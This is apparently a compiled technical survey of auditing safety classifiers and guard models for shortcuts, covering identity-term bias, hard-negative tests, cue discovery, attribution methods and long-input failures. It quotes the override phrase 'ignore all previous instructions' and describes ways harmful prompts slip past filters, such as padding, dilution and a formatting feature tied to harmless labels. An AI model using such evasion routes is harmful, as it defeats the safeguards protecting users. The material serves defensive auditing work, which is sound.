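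Templates make this easy to test because the same sentence can be filled with many group names. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) used 77,000 template-made texts with 50 identity terms. An early version of Perspective, a comment-scoring service owned by Google's parent company, gave high toxicity scores to harmless texts containing "homosexual", "gay" or "lesbian". A later version, built to reduce this bias, did so but didn't eliminate it. *SS-BERT* (2021) describes one early repair, in which researchers added harmless comments containing identity terms until the terms were no longer concentrated in toxic comments.

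A filter also has to distinguish an attack on a group from a reply to such an attack. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) chose 29 abilities to test, drawing on earlier research and interviews with civil society groups. Some of their tests use texts that share words with hate speech but are clearly harmless, as when somebody quotes an insult to condemn it. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extended the tests to ten languages, calls such texts contrastive non-hate.

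*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 audit of five commercial moderation services. One of the audit's datasets, ToxiGen, included 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them toxic. Google's service labelled 385 of the 400 toxic, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones (92.5%). Its false positive rate across all of ToxiGen was 39%.

This gap shows that the service treated texts about Jewish people differently, but not that the group's name was the cause. Those texts might be harder to classify, or their labels less reliable. Hartmann and colleagues also built 34 neutral pairs in which only the identity term changed, and compared each marginalised group's score with a dominant group's. They concluded from their experiments as a whole that the services frequently relied on identity terms. They left out toxic sentences because equivalent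 pairs are hard to write. A stereotype about one group may make no sense when applied to another, so the swap could change the correct label.

A language model can produce swaps in bulk. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) compares two ways of prompting one. When the model chose the replacement terms, it produced 15,175 edited posts and could fit each term to its context. With a fixed list of terms, it produced 21,562, and the researchers had more control over what changed. A fixed list is therefore better for an auditor who wants to compare particular groups.

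### Harmless requests with alarming words

Misuse filters can wrongly flag harmless prompts that contain words like "kill" and "bomb", much as toxicity filters wrongly flag group names. Developers often check for this with XSTest, a public test that includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.80% on XSTest for a guard model called Arbiter. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4.00% for a related model. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so the models made 12 and 10 mistakes, and a difference of two is too small to rank them. Both figures come from the models' developers, who may have trained on similar prompts.

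The NotInject test applies the same idea to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a text to take control of the model that processes it. Its prompts are harmless but contain words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". *InjecGuard* (2024), which introduced the test, found that none of the open-source detectors tested scored above 60%, when guessing would give 50%.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran several general guard models on NotInject and split the results by the number of trigger words. Out of about 113 prompts in each group, Granite flagged 2 with one trigger word and 12 with three. Qwen3Guard went from 0 to 4 and WildGuard from 1 to 3. Only Granite's increase is too large to dismiss as chance. A flag rate that rises with the number of trigger words is good evidence that a filter reacts to the words, but the prompts with three trigger words were different prompts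 from those with one, so other differences between them could explain the increase. Adding trigger words to the same prompt one at a time would rule that out.

A filter can pass hard negatives built around one cue and fail those built around another. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) set the threshold of several probes using harmless prompts with alarming words. At that threshold, a linear probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, while the monitored model refused only 4% of them. An auditor should therefore run every set of hard negatives at the single threshold planned for release. The harmful prompts should be run at the same threshold, because a filter that flags nothing would pass every set of hard negatives.

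Some apparent false positives are disagreements about the correct label. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its filter flagged prompts opening with "ignore all previous instructions" regardless of what followed, which is a shortcut. But in many of its other false positives, the benchmark had labelled as safe a prompt about covert poisoning or hiring someone to commit violence. A developer has an incentive to blame the benchmark, so someone outside the development team should read these cases.

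*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses hard negatives in training. For each kind of harm, its developers list the words that harmful and legitimate requests share and the legitimate uses most likely to cause confusion. The list for arson includes "accelerant" and "pour pattern", which fire investigators also use. The training data then contains these words under both labels. An auditor can use such a list to write new test prompts, but shouldn't produce them with the same generator as the training data.

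### Going from a cue in the data to a shortcut in the model

Each of these tests begins with a cue that somebody already suspected. *UNMASK* automates both the search for cues and the edits. On the inference dataset MNLI, it works as follows:

1. **Propose cues.** The language model GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels. It writes each suspected cue as a line of code that returns true or false, such as whether the second sentence contains "no", "not" or "never". Of 625 proposals, 172 remained after a second language model, Qwen3-32B, had checked that the code matched its description and the researchers had merged duplicates.
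2. **Test the link with the label.** Fisher's exact test gives the probability of an association at least this strong if the cue and label were unrelated. The program applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a level of 5%, and the odds ratio must be at least 1.5.
3. **Replicate.** The cue must pass again on the 30% of examples held back from the search. The program then ranks the survivors by odds ratio, coverage and precision, and keeps ten.
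4. **Screen the classifier.** On examples where the cue is present but the label isn't the one it predicts, the program checks whether the classifier still predicts that label more often than it does when the cue is absent.
5. **Remove the cue.** GPT-4o edits the text as little as it can while keeping the correct label. The program runs the line of code again to confirm that the cue has gone. Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without being told the intended answer, and a mismatch sends the text back for another attempt.
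6. **Measure the change.** The program confirms a cue if its removal lowers the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01.

All ten cues passed the screen in step 4 on both BERT and RoBERTa. The edits then confirmed nine on BERT and six on RoBERTa. An auditor who stopped at the screen would have reported four shortcuts in RoBERTa that the edits didn't confirm. Texts with a cue can differ from other texts in many ways, including difficulty, and the screen can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the cue.

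The table shows six of the ten.

| Cue | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change on BERT, points | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Is" or "there" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
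| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The cue in the last row has the strongest link with the label, yet the test didn't confirm that either model uses it. *UNMASK* presents this as proof that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model uses a cue. The general point is right, but this cue is weak evidence for it. Removing it lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, more than removing one of the confirmed cues did, and the result missed significance because there were only 27 pairs. *UNMASK* gives a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size, but that figure fits a significance level of 0.05. At the 0.01 level that the test used, the chance was about 15%, and roughly 120 pairs would have raised it to 80%.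 An auditor should record such a cue as "not confirmed" and collect more pairs.

The ten cues also overlap. Three measure shared words, six involve negation or absolute terms, and one measures length, so "nine of ten" describes perhaps three kinds of shortcut.

The procedure confirmed none of the suspected cues in film reviews, which were words such as "superb" and "terrible" with odds ratios averaging about 5. Thirteen of these words, across two datasets, had enough examples to test on BERT, and removing them changed the probability by less than one point on average. Eisenstein would call these words legitimate evidence of sentiment. The edited reviews had to keep their sentiment, so they still contained other words that expressed it, and BERT could use those. The result doesn't show what BERT would do with a review in which "superb" was the only praise.

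### Using the confirmed cues to repair a classifier

The CivilComments toxicity data show how the test can lead to a repair. *UNMASK* found ten cues there and confirmed all of them on both models. Six contained identity terms. Although the program had no access to the dataset's human annotations, these six cues together covered six of the eight groups that annotators had marked, all except "male" and "female".

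Removing a cue lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 points. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered it the most. Many people would say an insult is part of what makes a comment toxic, so the classifier may be right to use it. Someone who knows the moderation policy should review the confirmed cues before the team tries to remove their influence.

The repair retrains only the classifier's final layer, using rebalanced training examples. For each cue, the program sorts comments into four groups by whether the cue is present and whether the comment is toxic, then takes the same number from each group. It pools these samples across all the cues for retraining. Within each balanced sample the cue no longer predicts the label, so the retrained layer is less likely to rely on it.

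BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. The groups are the 16 combinations of eight identities and two labels. Earlier work that used hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy rose from 55.7% to 72.1%.

The quality of the cue list seems to have mattered more than confirming the cues by edits. A list of single words chosen by PMI gave 64.8%, while using all ten proposed cues gave 70.7%. The 71.8% came from using only the nine that also passed a stricter test, in which the edit removed one cue and left the others. Results varied by two or three points between training runs, so the 1.1-point gain from dropping the tenth cue could be noise.

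Repairs can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. A method called product of experts trains the classifier alongside a small model that receives only the cues, so the classifier gains less by learning them. Compared with the average for simpler cue lists, using the *UNMASK* cues in this method made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight groups but less accurate on toxic ones. A team that measured only false positives would have missed the lower accuracy on toxic comments.

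On MNLI, retraining BERT's final layer lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%, while a version of product of experts raised accuracy on the HANS test from 52.4% to 65.0%. No repair was best on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues reweight the training examples so that identity terms stop predicting abuse, a method that needs only a list of the terms. Whichever method the team uses, it should test the repaired filter on counterfactual pairs that were kept out of training.

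### Changing length and position

The padding, trimming and moved passages that produced the earlier test sets for length and position also work as edits in counterfactual pairs.

Suppose an auditor takes 200 harmful passages of about 50 tokens and runs five versions of each. These scores are invented:

| Version | Tokens | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Passage alone | 50 | 0.90 |
| Passage, then one sentence from an email | 70 | 0.88 |
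| Passage, then a long email | 500 | 0.56 |
| Passage, then a recipe | 500 | 0.59 |
| The same long email, then the passage | 500 | 0.32 |

Adding one sentence from an email barely lowers the score, so email text alone isn't the problem. Adding 450 tokens lowers it by about a third of a point whether they come from an email or a recipe, so the subject of the padding matters little. The two versions with the long email contain the same words, but the score falls from 0.56 to 0.32 when the passage moves to the end, so that difference is due to the order.

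Every edit that changes a text's length also changes something else. Padding adds new words, a new subject and often a new style, and it reduces the share of the text that is harmful. Repeating the original text adds no new vocabulary, but it makes the text unusually repetitive and may double the harmful content. Blank lines add tokens without adding words, but users rarely send text with 400 blank lines. Trimming can remove context that made the request harmful.

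To test whether length itself affects the score, the auditor can make several edits that change the length in the same way but differ in everything else. If adding emails, recipes and computer code all lower the score by a similar amount, length and dilution of the original text are better explanations than any one kind of padding. Replacing one padding with another of equal length is a useful control because it changes the words but not the length.

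The auditor can also trim long harmful texts by deleting harmless paragraphs, then have a person confirm that what remains is still harmful. Padding leaves awkward joins and trimming leaves gaps, so an effect that appears in both tests is unlikely to come from either flaw. To separate the effect of length from that of diluting the harmful content, the auditor can pad harmless passages too. If the classifier treats long texts as harmless, padding should also lower the scores of these passages, provided they start high enough to fall.

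### Errors that come from the edits

A model-written edit can change the correct label. For *UNMASK*, a reviewer read 100 accepted edits and judged that 94 kept their original label (45 of 50 on MNLI and 49 of 50 on CivilComments). The five MNLI failures were borderline, such as an edit that softened "never" to "rarely".

Even a few such failures matter when the measured effects are small. If an edit turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, a perfect classifier's probability of "contradiction" could fall by 100 percentage points. If one edit in ten did this, the average would fall by 10 points even though the classifier used no shortcut, and that is as large as most of the effects on MNLI. This explanation is unlikely for the three cues that only BERT used, because RoBERTa received the same edited texts and its probabilities changed by less than three points.

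The opposite error is an edit that leaves the cue in place. In one published example, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one knows" with "cannot" and "is unknown". The program's negation check matches "can't" but not "cannot", so it recorded the negation as removed. If BERT treats "can't" and "cannot" alike, this edit would make the cue look less important than it is. An auditor should check both the cue and the label in a sample of edits.

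That edit also removed four cues together, which is the default in *UNMASK*. The change in probability therefore reflects the whole edit, and *UNMASK* treats it as an upper limit on what each cue contributed. But removing cues one at a time can hide the effect of overlapping ones, as it did in the data check. On CivilComments, BERT passed the joint test for interjections but not the single one (p = 0.068). Running both kinds of edit shows which cues affect the probability alone and which do so only in combination.

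Language models that write edits have habits of their own. They may fix spelling, smooth the grammar or make an angry message more polite, and then every edited text differs from its original in style as well as in the cue. A control edit can measure this. The auditor asks the same model to reword each text and keep the cue, then subtracts:

$$\text{effect of the cue}\approx\overline{\Delta p}_{\text{cue removed}}-\overline{\Delta p}_{\text{reworded, cue kept}}$$

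If removing the cue lowers the score by 11 points and rewording alone lowers it by 4, the cue accounts for about 7 points. The auditor can also add the cue to texts that lack it. If the classifier uses the cue as a shortcut, adding it should raise the score and removing it should lower the score, whereas the editor's style should shift the score in the same direction in both tests.

Changing some cues means changing other things too. If an edit turns a Christian writer into a Muslim one, it isn't obvious whether "church" should become "mosque" or whether Christmas plans should stay. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026), which also uses a language model to write its counterfactuals, acknowledges that the result depends on assumptions about what causes what, which researchers generally can't validate. Before running the filter,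 the auditor should write down what each edit is allowed to change, so that nobody adjusts the rule to suit the result.

A search like this also misses cues that a line of code can't detect. A program can count words, digits and headings, but it has no simple test for urgency, condescension or an academic tone. When the researchers applied the search to one part of a reward-model benchmark, none of 95 candidate cues passed the statistical test, and they couldn't tell whether the data had no surface cues or only ones that their code couldn't express. Asking a language model to judge whether a cue is present would let the search cover more cues, but less accurately. In *UNMASK*'s check on ten simple cues, Qwen3-32B agreed with the code 93.9% of the time overall, but only 84.8% when a cue combined two conditions or involved a negation.

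## Looking inside the classifier for cues nobody listed

Editing texts can only test cues that somebody already suspects. An auditor who has the model's weights can look for other candidate cues by working out which parts of a text, or which patterns in the model's activations, influence its decision. The auditor still has to confirm each candidate by editing texts, as *UNMASK* does.

### Scoring each token

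Token attribution scores each token in a text by how much it contributed to the classifier's output. Software usually shows the scores as a heat map. If a filter blocks "Hypothetically, how do vaccines work?" and "Hypothetically" has the darkest colour, the auditor has a new cue to test.

The simplest methods use gradients. A classifier turns each token into a list of numbers $x_i$, called an embedding, and computes a score $f$ for a label from all $n$ embeddings. The gradient measures how fast $f$ changes when one embedding changes slightly. A method called gradient L2 uses the size of the gradient as the token's score:

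$$s_i=\left\lVert\frac{\partial f(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{\partial x_i}\right\rVert_2$$

Gradient times input multiplies each number in a token's gradient by the matching number in its embedding, then adds up the results. Positive and negative terms can cancel, so a token with a large gradient may still score near zero. Integrated gradients starts from a blank version of the text, moves towards the real text in small steps and averages the gradients along the way. LIME hides random sets of tokens, reruns the classifier up to thousands of times and fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which tokens are left visible, so it doesn't need gradients.

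These methods can give contradictory results. For one film-review sentence, gradient L2 gave the token "eastwood" the highest score and gradient times input gave it the lowest.

### Planting a shortcut to test the methods

Usually nobody knows which tokens a classifier used, so there is no way to check whether a heat map is right. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) solved this by planting a shortcut themselves. They took SST2, a dataset of short film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and added two made-up words to BERT's vocabulary. Two of the team, Filippova and Ebert (2022), give the words as "zeroa" and "onea" in a blog post with the same title.

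The researchers copied some of the sentences, inserted both words at random points and labeled each copy by the order of the two words. If "zeroa" came first, they labeled the copy negative, even if the rest of it was enthusiastic. The copies made the dataset 20% larger. The researchers also inserted just one of the words into some ordinary sentences without changing their labels, so neither word alone predicted the label.

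BERT trained on this mixture correctly labelled all of a test set in which every sentence contained the pair. BERT trained on the original data labelled 50% correctly, so nothing else in those sentences indicated the label, and the first model must have been using the planted words. Its accuracy on the ordinary test set hardly changed.

Precision at $k$ is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens that belong to the shortcut, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Here $k$ is 2, so a heat map with "onea" and "charming" on top has a precision of 0.5. The first column of the table covers this experiment. The second covers longer film reviews, of about 200 tokens, in which a planted word determined the label only if another planted word was present. The third repeats the first experiment with an LSTM, an older type of network.

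| Method | BERT, short sentences | BERT, long reviews | LSTM, short sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient L2 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| LIME | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Gradient times input | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.92 |

The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM. Scores also depended on small settings. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 on BERT when the blank text it used was made of mask tokens, but 0.14 with padding tokens. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its magnitude lowered the gradient method's score from 1.00 to about 0.42.

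All the figures come from single training runs, and none of the models is a current guard model. An auditor can't assume that gradient L2 will work on a different architecture, but can repeat the experiment there by planting a shortcut in a copy of the training data, retraining, and checking which method finds it. The auditor can then use that method to look for unknown shortcuts.

### When the user doesn't know what to look for

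High precision means that the shortcut is at the top of the heat map, but somebody still has to recognise it as a shortcut. That is easy with "zeroa", but harder with an ordinary word, because a reader can think up a reason for the classifier to use it.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with image classifiers trained on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They kept the models that had clearly learned the shortcut, meaning that adding the signal to another image changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they trained models that ignored all three signals.

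The heat maps did highlight the tag when the researchers knew about it and looked at images that contained it. They also highlighted it, to a lesser degree, for models that ignored it, which would be a false alarm in an audit. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

In a second experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The table gives median ratings for a classifier that relied on a planted signal, so lower ratings are better.

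| What participants saw | Not told about possible signals | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made uninformed participants more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Only people who knew about the possible signals and used TCAV rejected it, and TCAV measures how much the output depends on a concept the user has already named. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may still reveal unknown cues. For an audit, it is safer to assume that a person looking at a few heat maps will mostly find what they already suspected.

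### Comparing important words across datasets

One way to rely less on a reader's eye is to add up attributions over a whole dataset. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, did this with BERT in three steps:

1. They scored each word by its attention weight, which measures how much BERT draws on the word when it forms its summary of the text. They averaged the scores over all the sentences and lowered those of rare words.
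2. They ran the same classifier on a second dataset for the same task and looked for words that were important in only one of them. "Good" matters in reviews of both films and restaurants, whereas "Spielberg" matters only in film reviews.
3. They replaced each remaining word with close synonyms and kept the words whose replacement changed the accuracy most. Changing "bread" to "loaf" turned one kitchen review from negative to positive.

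Crowdworkers then judged whether each of the top 50 words determined the sentiment of the sentences it appeared in. Wang and colleagues counted the words that didn't as true shortcuts.

| Dataset | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The judgements show that the words shouldn't affect the classification, but they don't measure how much BERT relied on them. The perfect score for kitchen reviews is largely due to brand names such as Cuisinart, which clearly don't express sentiment. Step 3 gives better evidence of reliance, although an awkward synonym could also confuse the model.

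The researchers ran a second test with a known shortcut, using biographies of surgeons and physicians in which gender strongly predicted the job. Six of the ten highest-ranked words were gendered, and the top 50 included 9 of the 12 gendered words on an existing list. Hiding the shortcut words and retraining narrowed the accuracy gap between men's and women's biographies from 5.5 percentage points to 0.9, but mainly because accuracy on women's biographies fell from 99.5% to 92.4%.

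A filter team could run the same search on harmful prompts from two sources. The search would miss any cue that both sources share, which is a particular risk with synthetic data. It also considers only single words.

### Tracing an early decision to attention heads

Attributions can also start from the model's components. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to label excerpts from film reviews after planting one actor's name only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names occurred in 0.3% of about 25,000 training reviews.

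The model labelled 84% of positive test reviews correctly with the original names, but only 54% after the researchers inserted the "negative" actor. Its accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% after they inserted the "positive" actor. When the names occurred in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified nearly every review with a misleading name.

To find out where this happened, the researchers ran the same review with the planted name and with a neutral one, copied the activations of individual components from one run into the other, and measured how the prediction changed. Most of the effect came from a few attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and one head in layer 11 had the largest effect. Early layers retrieved information about the actor at the position of the name, and the heads moved it to the position where GPT-2 predicted the label.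 Copying only the activations along this pathway reproduced 57% of the shortcut's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones.

GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the activations at the name can't contain information about later words. The heads were therefore picking up evidence for a label that the model had formed before processing the rest of the review.

Eshuijs and colleagues turned this into a scoring method, head-based token attribution (HTA):

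$$\text{HTA}_i=\sum_h A_{h,i}\,D_{h,i}$$

$A_{h,i}$ is the attention from the final position to token $i$ in head $h$, and $D_{h,i}$ is how strongly the information the head would carry from that token favours one label over the other. The sum includes only heads with a large effect on the label.

In 1,000 positive reviews, HTA and LIME both separated the scores of planted names from those of random names better than integrated gradients did. HTA left a wider gap than LIME, which makes it easier to choose a threshold, and it needed one run of the model per text where LIME needed 3,000. Switching off the heads that HTA identified reduced the average accuracy lost to misleading names from about 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy with the original names by less than one point.

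This experiment, too, compared names the researchers already knew about, and it covered only one kind of shortcut. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that a model that uses the whole context may collect its evidence at a late token, such as the final full stop. HTA would then highlight the full stop, even though the evidence came from other tokens.

### Reading shortcuts from the trained weights

A model's errors reveal a shortcut only if the test set contains texts on which the shortcut fails. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2026) presents BEE, a method that doesn't need such texts.

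BEE uses an embedding model $M$, which turns a text, a phrase or a class name into a list of numbers of fixed length. A simple classifier on top has one list of weights for each class. BEE initially sets each list to the embedding of its class name, then trains the classifier on the labelled data. If a cue predicts a class, training moves that class's weights towards the cue's embedding.

To name the cue, BEE extracts key phrases from the training texts and uses a language model and a dictionary database to remove those that belong to the meaning of a class. It then scores each remaining phrase $c$ for class $k$ using the trained weights $w$:

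$$s_k(c)=w_k\cdot M(c)-\min_{j}\,w_j\cdot M(c)$$

A phrase gets a high score if it is much closer to one class than to the class it matches least. BEE keeps the phrases above the point where the ranked scores level off. The formula uses the final weights, not how much they changed during training, so a phrase that was already close to the class name before training can also score highly. Removing phrases related to the class is meant to prevent this.

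One test used doctors' notes on chest X-rays, labelled by whether the doctor had found a problem. BEE linked "chest examination" and "chest radiograph" to the "no finding" label. In the training notes, doctors named a disease when they found one and otherwise tended to mention only the examination. Păduraru and colleagues then wrote a sentence saying that both examinations had found disease, and the classifier labelled it "no finding". Adding "chest examination" to every note lowered recall on notes that reported a problem by only 2.2%, so the shortcut usually had little effect.

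The team also took the CivilComments toxicity data and removed every training example that contradicted the known identity cues. An ordinary classifier trained on the rest had a worst-group accuracy of 18.6%. Training the classifier to rely less on the phrases BEE had found raised this to 31.3%, still poor. BEE's list for offensive comments included "hate" and "troll", which may be legitimate evidence, like the insults on the *UNMASK* list.

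BEE works on a simple classifier on top of a fixed embedding model. If the filter is a guard model, BEE's results apply to a substitute classifier trained on the same data, so the auditor has to test the phrases on the guard model itself.

### Sparse features and a cue in synthetic data

Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations $x$ as a much longer list of numbers $h$, most of which are zero for any given token. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual training objective, where $\hat x$ is the reconstruction of $x$ from $h$:

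$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many of the numbers in $h$ at once. Each of these numbers is called a feature. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, which the auditor identifies by reading the texts that activate it.

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which they described as preliminary work, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained a classifier on such features to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. The classifier gives each feature a weight, so they could inspect the most important ones. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, which have no bearing on whether a request is dangerous.

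The feature was active in 10–15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, and most of those prompts were harmless. Somebody could exploit this link between the feature and harmless prompts to get harmful ones past the classifier, and past an ordinary probe trained on the same data. When the researchers removed the feature and retrained the classifier, performance fell on the synthetic datasets but stayed about the same on prompts written by people. A team that tested only on synthetic data would have concluded that removing the shortcut was a mistake.

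This example is the most relevant to a misuse filter because nobody had to suspect formatting in advance. But it is only one example, and a person had to notice that the feature was out of place.

Later tools make the search more systematic. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, which finds all the texts that activate a feature and counts how the classifier labelled them. Someone auditing a filter could use it to list the features most common in harmless texts that the filter blocked. The researchers tried it on a BERT model that sorts news articles by topic, using 6,144 features, with up to eight active for each token. Five PhD students found the rankings useful, but some complained that features were hard to interpret or that short excerpts didn't explain why a feature was active. The trial didn't measure whether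 the students could find a planted shortcut.

Sparse features can also help remove a shortcut. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a test in which researchers find the features that best predict an unwanted signal, set them to zero and retrain the classifier. This requires examples labelled for that signal, so it only works for a known cue. Sparse features may offer little benefit for classification itself. *AudioSAE* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that they had no advantage over linear probes in several tasks. That matters less in an audit, where the sparse classifier is only used to suggest cues to test on the real filter.

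### Why length doesn't appear on a token map

Length and turn count are properties of the whole text, so a heat map of individual tokens can't show them. Suppose a filter gives each token a harm value, averages the values and flags the text if the average is above 1. If one token has a value of 30 and the rest have zero, the filter flags the text only if it has fewer than 30 tokens.

| Text | Average | Decision | Share of gradient times input on the harmful word |
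|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 3.0 | Flag | 100% |
| 100 tokens | 0.3 | Pass | 100% |

Both heat maps look as they should, with all the colour on the harmful word. The texts differ only in length, and that difference reversed the classifier's decision. Gradient L2 wouldn't help here because it would give every token the same score.

These methods miss the effect of text length because they keep the number of tokens fixed. A gradient measures the effect of changing an embedding, not of adding another token. Integrated gradients compares the text with a blank text of the same length, and LIME usually hides tokens without removing them. One version of LIME deletes tokens, but it spreads the effect of length thinly over all of them. If the model collects information about length at a full stop or at the marker between two turns, a map might highlight that token, but an auditor could easily dismiss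 the highlight as noise.

Wang and colleagues' method and BEE can't list length either, because they only consider words and phrases. The closest parallel to length in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments is the blurred background, which also has no distinct object to highlight, and the heat maps performed worst on it.

Length can also distort a search through sparse features. SAEfarer counts a feature as active in a text if at least one token activates it. If a feature activates at random on one token in 1,000, it will be active in about 10% of 100-token texts and 99% of 5,000-token texts. When most long texts are harmless, this feature will appear to indicate harmlessness whatever it represents. The auditor should therefore compare texts of similar length.

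The auditor can check for this problem by padding a copy of the text and computing the heat map and the filter's score for both versions. If the same tokens rank highest in both maps but the score crosses the threshold, the map doesn't show what changed the decision. The length and position tests described earlier can identify it.

### Attributions over thousands of tokens

Bastings and colleagues found that attribution methods generally did worse on longer inputs. The long reviews they tested averaged only about 200 tokens, while a filter may have to process inputs of 20,000 tokens.

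Cues are harder to find in long texts partly because more tokens score high by chance. Suppose random variation in the scores follows a normal distribution and a real cue scores three standard deviations above the average. In a 20-token text, the cue will almost always rank first. In a 20,000-token text, about 27 other tokens will score higher by chance, so a list of the top ten will probably leave the cue out.

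Many small attribution scores can also outweigh a few large ones. If a 20,000-token input contains a 40-token harmful passage, and each token in that passage scores 100 times as much as each token outside it, the passage still receives only 17% of the total. An auditor who sums attributions by message could conclude that the filter based its decision on the harmless text.

LIME is impractical for a 20,000-token text because it has to estimate one weight per token, and 3,000 runs can't determine that many weights unless nearly all of them are zero. Integrated gradients needs 100 or more gradient computations for each text. Attention weights take less computation to obtain, but they have other problems when a guard model's input is long.

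Scoring whole messages or paragraphs is more practical. The auditor replaces one message at a time with harmless text of the same length, so that shortening the conversation doesn't affect the result, and records how much the filter's score changes. A conversation of 40 messages takes 41 runs, including one for the original. The auditor should also replace messages in pairs or larger groups because, as with overlapping cues, if two messages contain the same harmful request, replacing only one may barely change the score.

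## Guard models on long inputs: separating length, dilution and position

A filter may catch a harmful request in a short message but miss the same request in a long document. This can happen because the filter learned length as a cue, harmless text dilutes the harmful passage, truncation removes the passage before the model reads it, or the input is longer than any text in the training data.

Padding a harmful passage with harmless text can lower recall in all four cases, so an auditor needs other tests to tell them apart:

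| Cause | What to run | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Learned length cue | Harmless filler alone, at several lengths found in the training data | The harm score changes steadily as the filler gets longer |
| Dilution | Inputs of one fixed length with more or fewer copies of the harmful passage | The score rises with the passage's share of the text |
| Truncation | Two inputs that differ only in their last few hundred words | The scores are identical |
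| Untrained lengths | The harmful passage repeated until it fills the input | Recall holds up to about the longest training texts, then falls |

If filler alone gets the same score at 500 words and at 5,000, the filter probably isn't using length as a cue in that range. If dilution is the problem, the score of a harmful passage padded with filler moves towards the filler-only score as the padding grows.

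Truncation is the easiest cause to check, because an auditor can often find the input limit in the model's documentation. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier that detects attempts to manipulate a language model, has a limit of 512 tokens. Meta advises developers to split longer prompts into segments and scan each one.

### Several causes in one filter

The causes can occur together, as *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) found in a filter called kNNGuard. The filter compares a language model's activations for a new input with its activations for 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples, then scores the input by the labels of the most similar examples. All the examples had at most 256 tokens. In a content moderation test, the AUC was 0.742 for inputs within that limit but 0.554, close to guessing, for inputs above 1,000 tokens.

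Ronchetti then changed one thing at a time. Comparing long inputs with long examples raised the AUC from 0.554 to 0.722, which suggests that unfamiliar lengths were one cause. Taking a score at every 256th token and averaging the two highest raised it to 0.828, which suggests that dilution was another.

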